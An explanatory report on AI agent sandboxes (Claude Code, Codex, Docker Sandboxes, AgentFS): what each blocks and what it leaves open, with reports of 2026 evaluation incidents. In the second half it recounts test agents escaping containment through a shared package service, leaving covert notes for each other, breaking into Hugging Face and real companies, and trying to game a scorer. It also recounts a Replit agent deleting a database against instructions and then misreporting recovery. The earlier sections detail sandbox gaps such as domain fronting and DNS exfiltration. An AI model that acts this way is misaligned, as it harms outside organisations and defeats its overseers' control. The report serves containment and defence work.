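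Browsers can also use web addresses to decide which data belongs together. An agent may read a private file, an email and a stranger's web page into the same context, which is the text the model works from. No process boundary separates them within that context, so a process-based design like Site Isolation can keep a secret out but can't protect it from other text once it is inside.

Web attackers usually need one flaw to take over the browser's renderer and another to escape the renderer's sandbox. An agent with permission to run commands can already run programs it chooses inside its sandbox, so the first barrier is missing. The agent may not try to escape, but someone who misleads it could use the same access.

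Browsers have also been better maintained than most agents' sandboxes are likely to be. *Browser Security*, by Reis, Barth and Pizano, describes sandboxing as only one part of protecting users and notes that many people keep running vulnerable versions after a fix exists. Chrome's automatic updates shorten that delay, and its developers could test Site Isolation on a fraction of users before releasing it to everyone. Google and other browser makers have for years paid outside researchers to report flaws in software that millions of people run in much the same form. An operator who builds an agent's sandbox from a container, a proxy and a few local settings may be the only person who ever tests that combination.

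## What do the sandboxes of AI agents block, and what do they let through?

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the actions the model requests. A coding agent, for example, reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands to test the result. The model usually runs on a company's servers, while the program runs on the user's computer or in a VM. A sandbox restricts the program and its commands, but whatever the agent reads still goes to the company that runs the model, as Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* points out.

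Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are coding agents with built-in sandboxes. Docker Sandboxes and AgentFS, from the database company Turso, are separate products that can hold either agent. The sandboxes differ in how much of the agent they enclose. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the shell commands that the model runs and the processes they start. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the one in Codex covers both commands and the agent's own file operations. Docker Sandboxes runs the whole agent in a microVM, and AgentFS gives the whole agent a restricted view of the computer's files. Codex's sandbox is on by default, but Claude Code users have to turn theirs on.

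The table shows the default settings once each sandbox is running. The first column is based on Anthropic's documentation, the second on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Permissions*, and the third on Docker's *Default security posture* and *Isolation layers*. The last is based on Turso's *AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem*, which announced version 0.4, and *Copy-on-Write Overlays*, from June 2026. A tool server is a program that gives an agent extra abilities, such as searching a database, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A Git hook is a script that Git, the usual system for recording versions of a project, runs automatically.

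| | Claude Code (October 2026) | Codex on the user's computer (April–July 2026) | Docker Sandboxes, started in a project folder (November–December 2026) | AgentFS (version 0.4, June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Passed through for the whole computer, unless the user denies a path | Passed through for most of the computer; beta profiles can deny paths | Passed through for the project folder; blocked for nearly all the rest of the host | Passed through for the whole computer |
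| Writing files | Passed through in the project and a temporary folder; blocked elsewhere | Passed through in the project and temporary folders; needs approval elsewhere | Passed through in the project folder; otherwise stays in the microVM | Redirected in the project; blocked elsewhere, with exceptions |
| Deleting files | As for writing | As for writing | As for writing | As for writing |
| Network access | Filtered by host name; the list of allowed hosts starts empty | Blocked | Filtered by destination; the allowed list has some broad entries | Not limited |
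| Credentials | Readable in files, unless the user protects them | Readable in files, unless a profile denies them | Keys stay on the host, and a proxy adds them to requests | Readable in files |
| Helper tools | Local tool servers run outside, with the user's full access | Tool servers and app connectors have separate controls | Local tool servers run on the host | Inside, if the agent starts them |
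| Files the user may later run | Git hooks and editor settings blocked; build scripts passed through | Git's folder and the agent's settings blocked; build scripts passed through | Passed through, including Git hooks | Project files stay in a separate layer until the user copies them out |

Other agents have stricter defaults. As of September 2026, OpenClaw's Docker backend ran an agent's tools in a container with no network, a read-only root file system and none of root's capabilities. In March 2026, Docker's own defaults allowed internet access and blocked private networks, but by November they blocked outgoing connections unless a rule allowed the destination.

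### Broad reading and narrow writing

AgentFS is the clearest example of this asymmetry. It puts an overlay on the project folder, so the agent reads the original files but its changes go into a database. In Turso's demonstration, an agent deletes a project's README file and can no longer see it, but Git on the host reports no changes. The overlay doesn't stop writes to other folders, so AgentFS makes most of the rest of the computer read-only. The agent can still write to some folders, including those where Claude Code and other tools keep settings and packages.

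The agent can still read everything, and neither the overlay nor the read-only rule limits its network access. Used alone, AgentFS therefore protects the user's files from changes but not from theft, like sandbox B in the photo organiser example.

Reading is harder to restrict than writing because a project's output mostly stays in its own folder, but building it may require compilers, libraries and settings from all over the disk. One of OpenAI's example profiles blocks reading by default and allows it only in folders that contain common tools, which an agent needs to work. Somebody has to work out which folders to allow.

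A sandbox that leaves reading open lets an agent read passwords and keys. Anthropic warns that Claude Code can read credential files by default and has no built-in list of such files to block. Users can block individual paths or turn on a setting that blocks most of their personal folders. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* reported in April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything on the computer, whatever the configuration. OpenAI's July documentation describes beta profiles that block reading, so a later version may behave differently, but a user with secrets on the disk has good reason to test it.

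A microVM lets an agent read only what the user shares, but that may still be too much. Docker offers a "clone mode" in which the agent works on a private copy of the project and can't change the original. To make the copy, Docker gives the microVM read-only access to the entire project folder, including files that Git ignores, such as the .env files where developers often keep passwords.

Docker treats the clipboard the opposite way. Programs in the microVM can write text to the host's clipboard but can't read from it. This keeps a copied password private. However, a user might paste text that a program in the microVM put there, so Docker recommends checking the clipboard after running untrusted code.

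Sandboxes can also treat credentials asymmetrically, by letting a program use a key without reading it. Docker's proxy adds the user's keys to requests after they leave the microVM. Claude Code can optionally give commands a placeholder and substitute the real key in requests to chosen hosts. Docker also forwards requests to the host's SSH agent, a program that holds the keys for logging in to other computers. Code in the microVM can authenticate with those keys through the SSH agent but can't copy them. For secrets that a project needs only during installation, OpenAI's cloud version of Codex goes further and removes them before the AI agent starts.

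### Why the network filter sees names but not contents

On Linux, a sandboxed command in Claude Code runs in its own isolated network namespace and can reach the outside only through a proxy on the host machine. The proxy checks the requested hostname against the allowed list. If the name is new, Claude Code normally asks the user or, in its "auto mode", a separate model that reviews actions. Once the proxy approves a connection, it passes on the encrypted contents without examining them.

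The filter can therefore control which site a program contacts but not what it sends there. Many sites store data for anyone with an account. If a user allows GitHub so that an agent can download code, the agent can also upload private files to a stranger's GitHub project. Docker warns that its default list includes an entry for all of Google's programming interfaces, which cover many services besides AI. OpenAI says its domain rules don't determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy.

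Anthropic warns that a program can also evade hostname filtering through domain fronting, in which it names an allowed host to the proxy but uses the encrypted connection to reach another one. An experimental setting lets Claude Code's proxy decrypt traffic, but only to substitute credentials. Anyone who wants to inspect the contents has to supply another proxy.

An allowed name might also lead to an address on the user's own machine, where private services may be running. Codex and Claude Code both check for this, but before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address the name produced. OpenAI calls Codex's check a best effort because an attacker may be able to change the address afterward.

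Web search can give an agent information from a site without connecting it to that site. By default, Codex gets search results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This reduces the risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a page or file. The risk remains because the index can contain such pages too.

### Tool servers outside the sandbox

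Claude Code runs local MCP servers outside the sandbox, as ordinary programs with the user's full access. Its built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages also run outside the sandbox, under separate permission rules. Setting the sandbox to deny reads of a folder therefore stops shell commands from reading it, but not Claude Code's own file-reading tool. The sandbox's list of allowed hosts doesn't limit the web-fetching tool either.

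The reading tool is an indirect route of the kind Garfinkel described. A user can close both routes to a file with a deny rule in the permission settings, because the sandbox also applies those rules. A deny rule set only in the sandbox's own settings does not block the reading tool.

Docker's microVM is a stronger boundary, but agents inside it can use MCP servers through a gateway on the host, where any local servers also run. If one of these starts a container, it uses the host's own Docker software, which the agent can't reach directly. Docker advises users to treat local MCP servers as trusted parts of the host.

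These MCP servers do a similar job to the broker in a browser. But a browser's developers write the broker to distrust the sandboxed program's requests, while MCP servers come from many authors, some of whom may not have considered a hostile caller.

Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a VM or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program that applies the same restrictions to any process. This also puts the file tools, tool servers and hooks inside the boundary. The boundary must still let Claude Code contact the model and write to its own settings folder.

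### Files written inside and run outside

A sandbox restricts a program while it runs, but the files the program writes can last much longer. Suppose an agent in a Docker microVM edits the build script of a project that the user has shared, which is a normal part of its job. When the user later builds the project in an ordinary terminal, the agent's code runs on the host with all the user's access, even though the microVM has worked as designed.

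Many project files can cause this. Docker's list includes build scripts, editor settings that start tasks when someone opens the project, and instructions that a remote server follows whenever someone uploads a new version. Git hooks are easy to miss because they run during everyday actions, such as saving a version, and don't appear in Git's usual list of changes.

Claude Code and Codex block some of these writes even inside the project. Codex makes Git's folder and its own settings read-only. Claude Code protects Git hooks, shell start-up files, editor settings and its own configuration files. Anthropic explains that a command that can edit Claude Code's configuration could grant itself permissions or add a tool server that runs outside the sandbox. Build scripts stay writable because developers often ask agents to change them.

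The protection also depends on the operating system. On macOS, Anthropic's sandbox runtime checks each write as it happens. On Linux, it lists the protected files at launch, so the list doesn't cover a project that the agent creates or downloads later. Anthropic therefore advises Linux users to review whatever an unattended session has created.

AgentFS keeps project files in its separate layer until the user copies them out, but one of its exceptions lets the agent write to Claude Code's settings folder on the host. Claude Code's own sandbox protects most of that folder. An agent inside AgentFS could therefore change settings that take effect the next time the user starts Claude Code without AgentFS.

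Docker sandboxes can also share a folder of skills, which are instructions and scripts for agents. The folder is read-only by default, but if the user gives one sandbox write access, an agent there can change the skills that agents in the other sandboxes follow. An agent can also change a file outside the project by editing a hard link to it inside the project, because Docker checks only the path the agent used.

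In clone mode, the agent's edits reach the host only when the user fetches them, and the user then chooses which to merge. Docker recommends reviewing an agent's changes as if they came from an untrusted stranger. As with one-way isolation, the host's safety depends partly on how carefully the user reviews the changes.

### The vendors' case for leaving openings

Without a sandbox, the usual way to control an agent is to ask the user to approve each command. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* argues that people who repeatedly click "approve" pay less attention to what they are approving. OpenAI makes the same argument and adds that a sandbox lets the agent do routine work inside a boundary the user has already accepted. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* also presents fewer prompts as a main benefit.

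A sandbox only works if it lets ordinary tasks succeed. If it blocked every download, developers would soon turn it off. OpenAI describes a compromise for its own staff, in which it allows the network destinations it expects Codex to need, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It also lets some common, harmless commands run outside the sandbox.

Research partly supports the vendors. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers. One examined 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted file access and constantly approving its actions. Another tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found ways around 69% to 98.6% of them, depending on the kind of bypass. That is a reason to restrict what a command can reach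 instead of trying to recognise dangerous commands by their text. But neither result shows that a sandbox must allow any particular kind of access, such as reading the whole disk.

Fewer prompts also mean less human review. In one of Claude Code's modes, a sandboxed command can change project files without the user's approval, even when the user has set the file-editing tool to require it.

The products also differ in what they do when a command can't run in the sandbox. Some tools don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so the model may request to rerun a failed command outside it. Depending on the settings, the user or a second model decides whether to allow this, or a standing rule approves it. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. An administrator can change both behaviours. On macOS, Codex doesn't run a command if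 the system can't enforce the chosen policy, which is closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny by default.

### Disclosed flaws and the vendors' responses

Vendors document the openings described so far. Researchers and users have also found cases where a sandbox did not work as documented.

In September 2025 OpenAI fixed a flaw in Codex's command-line program that let the model's output influence the sandbox's boundary. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* explains that Codex could treat a path generated by the model as the writable folder, even if that path was outside the folder where the user had started the session. Commands could then write anywhere the Codex process could, though the network block still worked. The flaw received a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. Version 0.39.0 fixes it by basing the boundary on where the user started the session, and version 0.4.12 of the code editor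 extension also has a fix.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime had the opposite failure, in its network limits. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), it did not properly enforce those limits if the policy listed no allowed domains. A user might reasonably expect an empty list to block everything. Anthropic fixed the error in version 0.0.16. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity score of only 1.8, but the error could still be serious for someone who relied on the network block to protect readable secrets.

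Two hosted services that run code for an AI system on the vendor's machines blocked ordinary internet traffic but still looked up domain names. These lookups could carry data out, as could the name-server queries that Sun and colleagues classed as reads.

The first was the code interpreter in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore. According to BeyondTrust (2026), whose researchers found the gap, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had advertised the interpreter's Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation". Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that AWS first called the behaviour intended and changed its documentation instead of the service. AWS took further steps after the research became public, and BeyondTrust confirmed on 22 April 2026 that this way of sending data out no longer worked. By May, AWS said the mode gave limited access to AWS services,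 including S3 storage.

The second was the environment where ChatGPT runs code and analyses data. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the problem on 20 February and that there was no evidence of malicious use. According to Salmon (2026), in *ChatGPT flaw let hackers steal data via DNS queries*, OpenAI said it had already identified the underlying issue itself. Among the products in the table, Docker now applies its network policy to name lookups as well, and Claude Code gives sandboxed commands no direct route to a name server.

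Some flaws take effect before a sandbox matters. Rashidi describes two in Claude Code that involved opening an unfamiliar project. One (CVE-2025-59536) let the project's code run before the user had agreed to trust it, and the other (CVE-2026-21852) let a malicious project obtain the user's Anthropic keys at the same stage. Anthropic fixed them in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65. Both broke Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that checks must also work during start-up.

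Contestants revealed more flaws at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays for previously unknown ones. Its category for coding agents excluded attacks that only manipulated the model's text or relied on unsafe settings. Contestants still broke into Codex and the coding agent Cursor. According to Rashidi, several attempts on Codex and Claude Code used flaws the vendors already knew about.

### What a sandbox can undo

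AgentFS and Docker's clone mode both leave the original files intact, so a user who dislikes an agent's work can easily undo it. In AgentFS, the user can compare the changed files with the originals and delete the session. In clone mode, the user can remove the microVM without fetching anything.

Deleting the session does not undo what the agent did over the network, just as removing the photo organiser's container did not take back what it had sent to a website. If an agent has changed a remote database, undoing the change depends on whoever controls that database.

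In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a company that helps people write and host software, deleted the live production database of an application that Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, had told the agent to make no more changes. The agent then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and recovered the data.

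He got the records back because the service that hosted the database had kept an earlier version. An overlay over the project folder would have preserved every source file but not the records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. This applies redirection to a database. The agent works on a development copy, and its mistakes affect only that copy as long as it has no credentials for the production database.

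## How did a permitted package service become a way out of OpenAI's test environment?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran in separate containers without direct internet access, but they shared a service for installing software packages. They used this service to send each other messages and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

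OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

### The test environment

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack that retrieves a hidden piece of data, called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, which made the sandbox more important than usual.

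Each run had its own container, according to OpenAI's technical report. Agents often need to install packages, so OpenAI let the containers fetch them from Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory downloads packages from public collections and caches copies for later requests. Many runs shared the same Artifactory credentials. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls this kind of package-only access a common pattern. ExploitGym's creators used a similar setup in their own tests.

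| Channel and operation | What OpenAI intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Contact the internet directly | Blocked | The network controls refused an agent that tried |
| Fetch packages through Artifactory | Filtered | Flaws let agents fetch from other places too |
| Store data in Artifactory | Not part of the plan | Agents left messages there |
| Communicate with agents in other runs | Blocked for most runs | Agents did so through Artifactory |

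### Notes in the package service

The trouble began during training on 8 May, two months before the break-in, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files and failed, but while trying, it left a file of its own in the service.

Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began writing their own. The credentials OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them store files, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw to leave notes.

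By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in Artifactory that gave them internet access. Artifactory could reach the internet to download packages, and the flaw let agents direct its requests to other destinations. This technique, called server-side request forgery, gets a server to send a request that the attacker can't send directly. It is an indirect route of the kind Garfinkel described. Agents passed on what they learned in their notes, so a discovery in one run helped the others.

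On 26 June, agents exploited a different flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. Their heavy use of the service made it unavailable on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it over the next two days.

### How a read service connected separate runs

OpenAI's agents only needed to read packages, but Artifactory also accepted writes, and one run could read what another had stored there. This made it a storage channel in Lampson's sense. Wijk and colleagues say that, as they understand it, Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep different users' activity separate. The lack of separation is harmless in an office where programmers want to share packages, but in a test it connects runs that the testers assume are independent.

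Agents could learn about each other before any of them left a message, because the cache listed what its users had fetched. In July, some agents noticed from this list that others were working in parallel. Reading from a cache that records each request also sends information out, as name-server queries do.

The connection let agents combine their work. An agent running out of its compute budget passed its research to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. Others ended their own runs early, or risked breaking them, to learn something for the group. A lone agent has no reason to try such an experiment because its run would end before it could use the result.

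The service also connected runs that took place at different times. On 19 July, agents using another internal model found material for forging credentials in a part of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. Earlier agents had left the material there, and the later agents used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory.

Like Artifactory, a web cache gave agents more access than OpenAI intended. The cache had central controls and let agents in some runs visit websites. On 26 May, agents in these runs created a storage area on Hugging Face and set up a relay to other websites, using credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July break-in.

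### Why removing the first notes did not close the channel

When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, it removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. The rebuild erased the agents' notes as a side effect. OpenAI was trying to stop agents from becoming administrators, and the managers leading the response did not know how important the notes were.

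Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents were communicating again, this time through directory names. An agent created a directory in the cache with its message as the name, and others read it by listing the directories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the requests to create these directories needed no login. According to Wijk and colleagues, the permissions needed to install packages were enough.

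A directory name can hold only a short message, but nothing effectively limited how many directories the agents created. They split files into pieces and put each piece in a separate directory name. Wijk and colleagues identified more than 5,000 files that agents sent this way between 7 and 13 July, spread over nearly a million names. Restricting the form of a bill, as Lampson suggested, does little if a program can send as many bills as it likes.

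Blocking new directories would not have been enough either, because agents also left messages in the labels attached to cached items. Some asked for web pages with made-up names, which the service then stored where others could see them. OpenAI estimates that the directory names in one part of the cache carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory in that period. The other methods were minor, but agents already knew them and could have used them more.

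The made-up page names are the hardest case because the agent only has to request something, so making the service read-only for its users doesn't block these requests. An operator could instead give each run its own cache, which resembles Lampson's idea of a private copy, or prepare a fixed collection of packages that no request can change. A fixed collection would also need no internet connection during the test, but agents couldn't install anything the operator had left out.

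Erasing the notes also didn't remove what the models had learned. The main model in the July incident, an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, had trained while the earlier notes and internet access were available. OpenAI later examined one of the training runs that contributed to this model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

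### Past the network control and into Hugging Face

Agents regained internet access through Artifactory on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. An incident the next day shows most clearly that the containment failed at Artifactory. An agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to contact the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then exploited flaws in Artifactory and reached the internet through it.

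The control therefore blocked direct access to the internet. But Artifactory had its own permission to reach the internet, and the control did not stop requests that Artifactory sent on an agent's behalf. Escaping the container had not given the agent internet access, and an agent that stayed in its container could still use Artifactory.

JFrog says the flaws were previously unknown and that it has released fixes for all customers. Willison (2026) reports that the release notes credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65925* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind, though it may not be one the agents used. Someone with permission to read one type of package collection could make Artifactory send requests to unintended addresses and return the responses. The notice rates the flaw's severity as medium, 6.5 out of 10, but in a sandbox whose only permitted connection is the package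 service, a flaw like this can defeat the whole network boundary.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. From 11 to 13 July, agents used these credentials and several flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of its production servers. They also obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

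Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, gives the company's account of the break-in. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. The agents got in through the software that processes uploaded datasets, another service that has to accept material from strangers. Hugging Face closed the two routes they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work, so they used an open model on their own machines. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports the company's later count of about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half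 days.

Agents also continued to attack OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the tests. The next day, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

### The tasks nobody had solved

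The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, OpenAI's name for the shared notes. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

An unsolved task may still be solvable, but Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators think 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. That is more than the 22% of tasks that went unsolved, perhaps because some agents retrieved the right flag another way. An agent given an impossible task can succeed only by cheating, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent.

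OpenAI said at first that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. The independent review found instead that most of those that joined the attack hoped to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Within hours of setting up the July message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they obtained each flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

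Tens of thousands of agents took part in the tests. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. Agents with hard tasks were more likely to find the board, so this doesn't show that 90% of all the agents would have joined.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

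OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to move through the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
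- On 5 July, after the outage, staff found that agents had become administrators of Artifactory. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, but restarted cyber evaluations two days later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them should have triggered an earlier response. Part of the problem was that the people who dealt with the broken package service in July didn't know about the message board, so they had no reason to ask whether the new service would let agents communicate again.

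OpenAI used other AI models to monitor the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this claim after it knew what had happened, and an alert helps only if somebody then stops the test, which nobody did in June.

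### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, required microVMs for all runs in this research environment and initially denied them any outbound network access. It cut off Artifactory and later removed it from the environment.

These measures address different failures. A microVM makes it harder for an agent to take over the machine around its sandbox, but an agent inside one could still have left notes in Artifactory. Removing Artifactory stopped agents from both leaving notes there and using it to reach the internet. Agents still need packages and sometimes web pages, and OpenAI now allows some runs to use a cached internet service. Agents wrote to outside sites through a similar service in May, so its replacement needs the same scrutiny.

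OpenAI has also put two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk runs, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. If a flaw defeats one layer, the other should still block the traffic, but this fails if both layers make an exception for the same vulnerable service. OpenAI's new rules therefore prohibit indirect as well as direct internet access for these runs. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that the runs can still reach, and developing a way to test these boundaries continuously.

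OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and tests that involve tools. GPT-5.6 Sol is the public model that made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. When a severe alert arrives, staff should pause the run unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Containment or behaviour?

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" and that the models got out by exploiting an unknown flaw. It called for improvements to both containment and the models' behaviour. Its August summary puts more weight on behaviour, listing cheating, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. The summary also says that the tests lacked safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and that OpenAI had "tested and validated"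 the sandbox.

The previously unknown flaws explain how agents reached the internet, but not how they sent the first messages, which they did with access they already had. By July, OpenAI staff had also seen agents get past the sandbox's limits. The technical report discusses containment more openly and acknowledges that blocking direct internet access is not enough when agents can reach and exploit shared services.

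There is also good evidence that the models' behaviour mattered. OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents during training for completing a task by breaking into parts of their environment, and such probing became more common during one of the main model's training runs. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when given the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products.

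Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, but ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did, and none tried to alert a human. The review did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check its technical report, so it doesn't establish how far containment was to blame. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse more than 70,000 messages and files, even though agents using that model had joined the attack.

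Cotra, one of the reviewers, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will soon be better at finding holes (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during tests.

Training agents to behave better protects less when they share a channel. One agent started the main message board in July, and one found the Hugging Face credentials that the others used. Even if training makes such agents rare, a test with tens of thousands of runs may include a few, and a shared service can pass their discoveries to all the rest.

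## What did models do when a test environment was connected to the real internet?

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw to reach the internet. In other tests in 2026, models already had access. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities for their developers, had left the connection open by mistake, while AISI had opened it on purpose. Models in both sets of tests attacked real organisations or people.

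### Anthropic's search of its own tests

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents, which involved six of 141,006 runs. In each incident, a Claude model broke into a different organisation's systems.

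The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden flag. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines did have access, and neither company knew this until the review. By the time of the disclosure, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

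Anthropic would have marked the internet as blocked in a containment table, but the environment allowed access to it. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the instructions in one of the tests gave the internal addresses of the simulated target. The models in that test were not told that everything else was off limits.

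### How three models read the evidence

Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the six runs. It failed to find the flag on its assigned target, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. Irregular says it normally checks for such overlaps but had missed this little-known site. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data, which Anthropic considered the most serious effect of the three incidents. In one run it also deleted a user's account. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real but never stopped for that reason, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

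Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It later concluded that the internet it was using wasn't real. It didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the websites' identities, although they were genuine, and it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that they were staged. When security scanners installed its package, it assumed they were part of the exercise too.

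The third model was an internal research model that Anthropic does not plan to release. Its assigned target shut down partway through the test. The model found it could reach the internet, tested whether the internet was real, and decided it was in a sealed replica. It then broke into one company's systems while looking for the flag. Later it noticed that the company was unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

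Anthropic pointed out in July that only the newest of the three models had stopped by itself, but warned against drawing conclusions from so few cases. Its researchers later re-ran this model from the point where it had stopped, and it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of the re-runs, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. When they offered the model a way to end a broken task without a penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target.

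### The runs that the first search missed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, reported that the July search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

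That model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to quit failed because of another configuration mistake. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outside party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity. An automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

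Anthropic evidently had no reliable record of which runs were connected to the internet, so it had to infer this from what the models wrote and did. This method may miss connections that no model tried to use.

Meta was also affected. It disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access and that the model then exploited a flaw at another company, according to Scientific American. An Irregular spokesperson attributed this to the same test environment problem that affected Anthropic, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. These incidents were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

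Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. This made them hard to find, especially because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity. Irregular now plans to check before each run that the fictional names in a test don't match real ones.

### A test with the internet open on purpose

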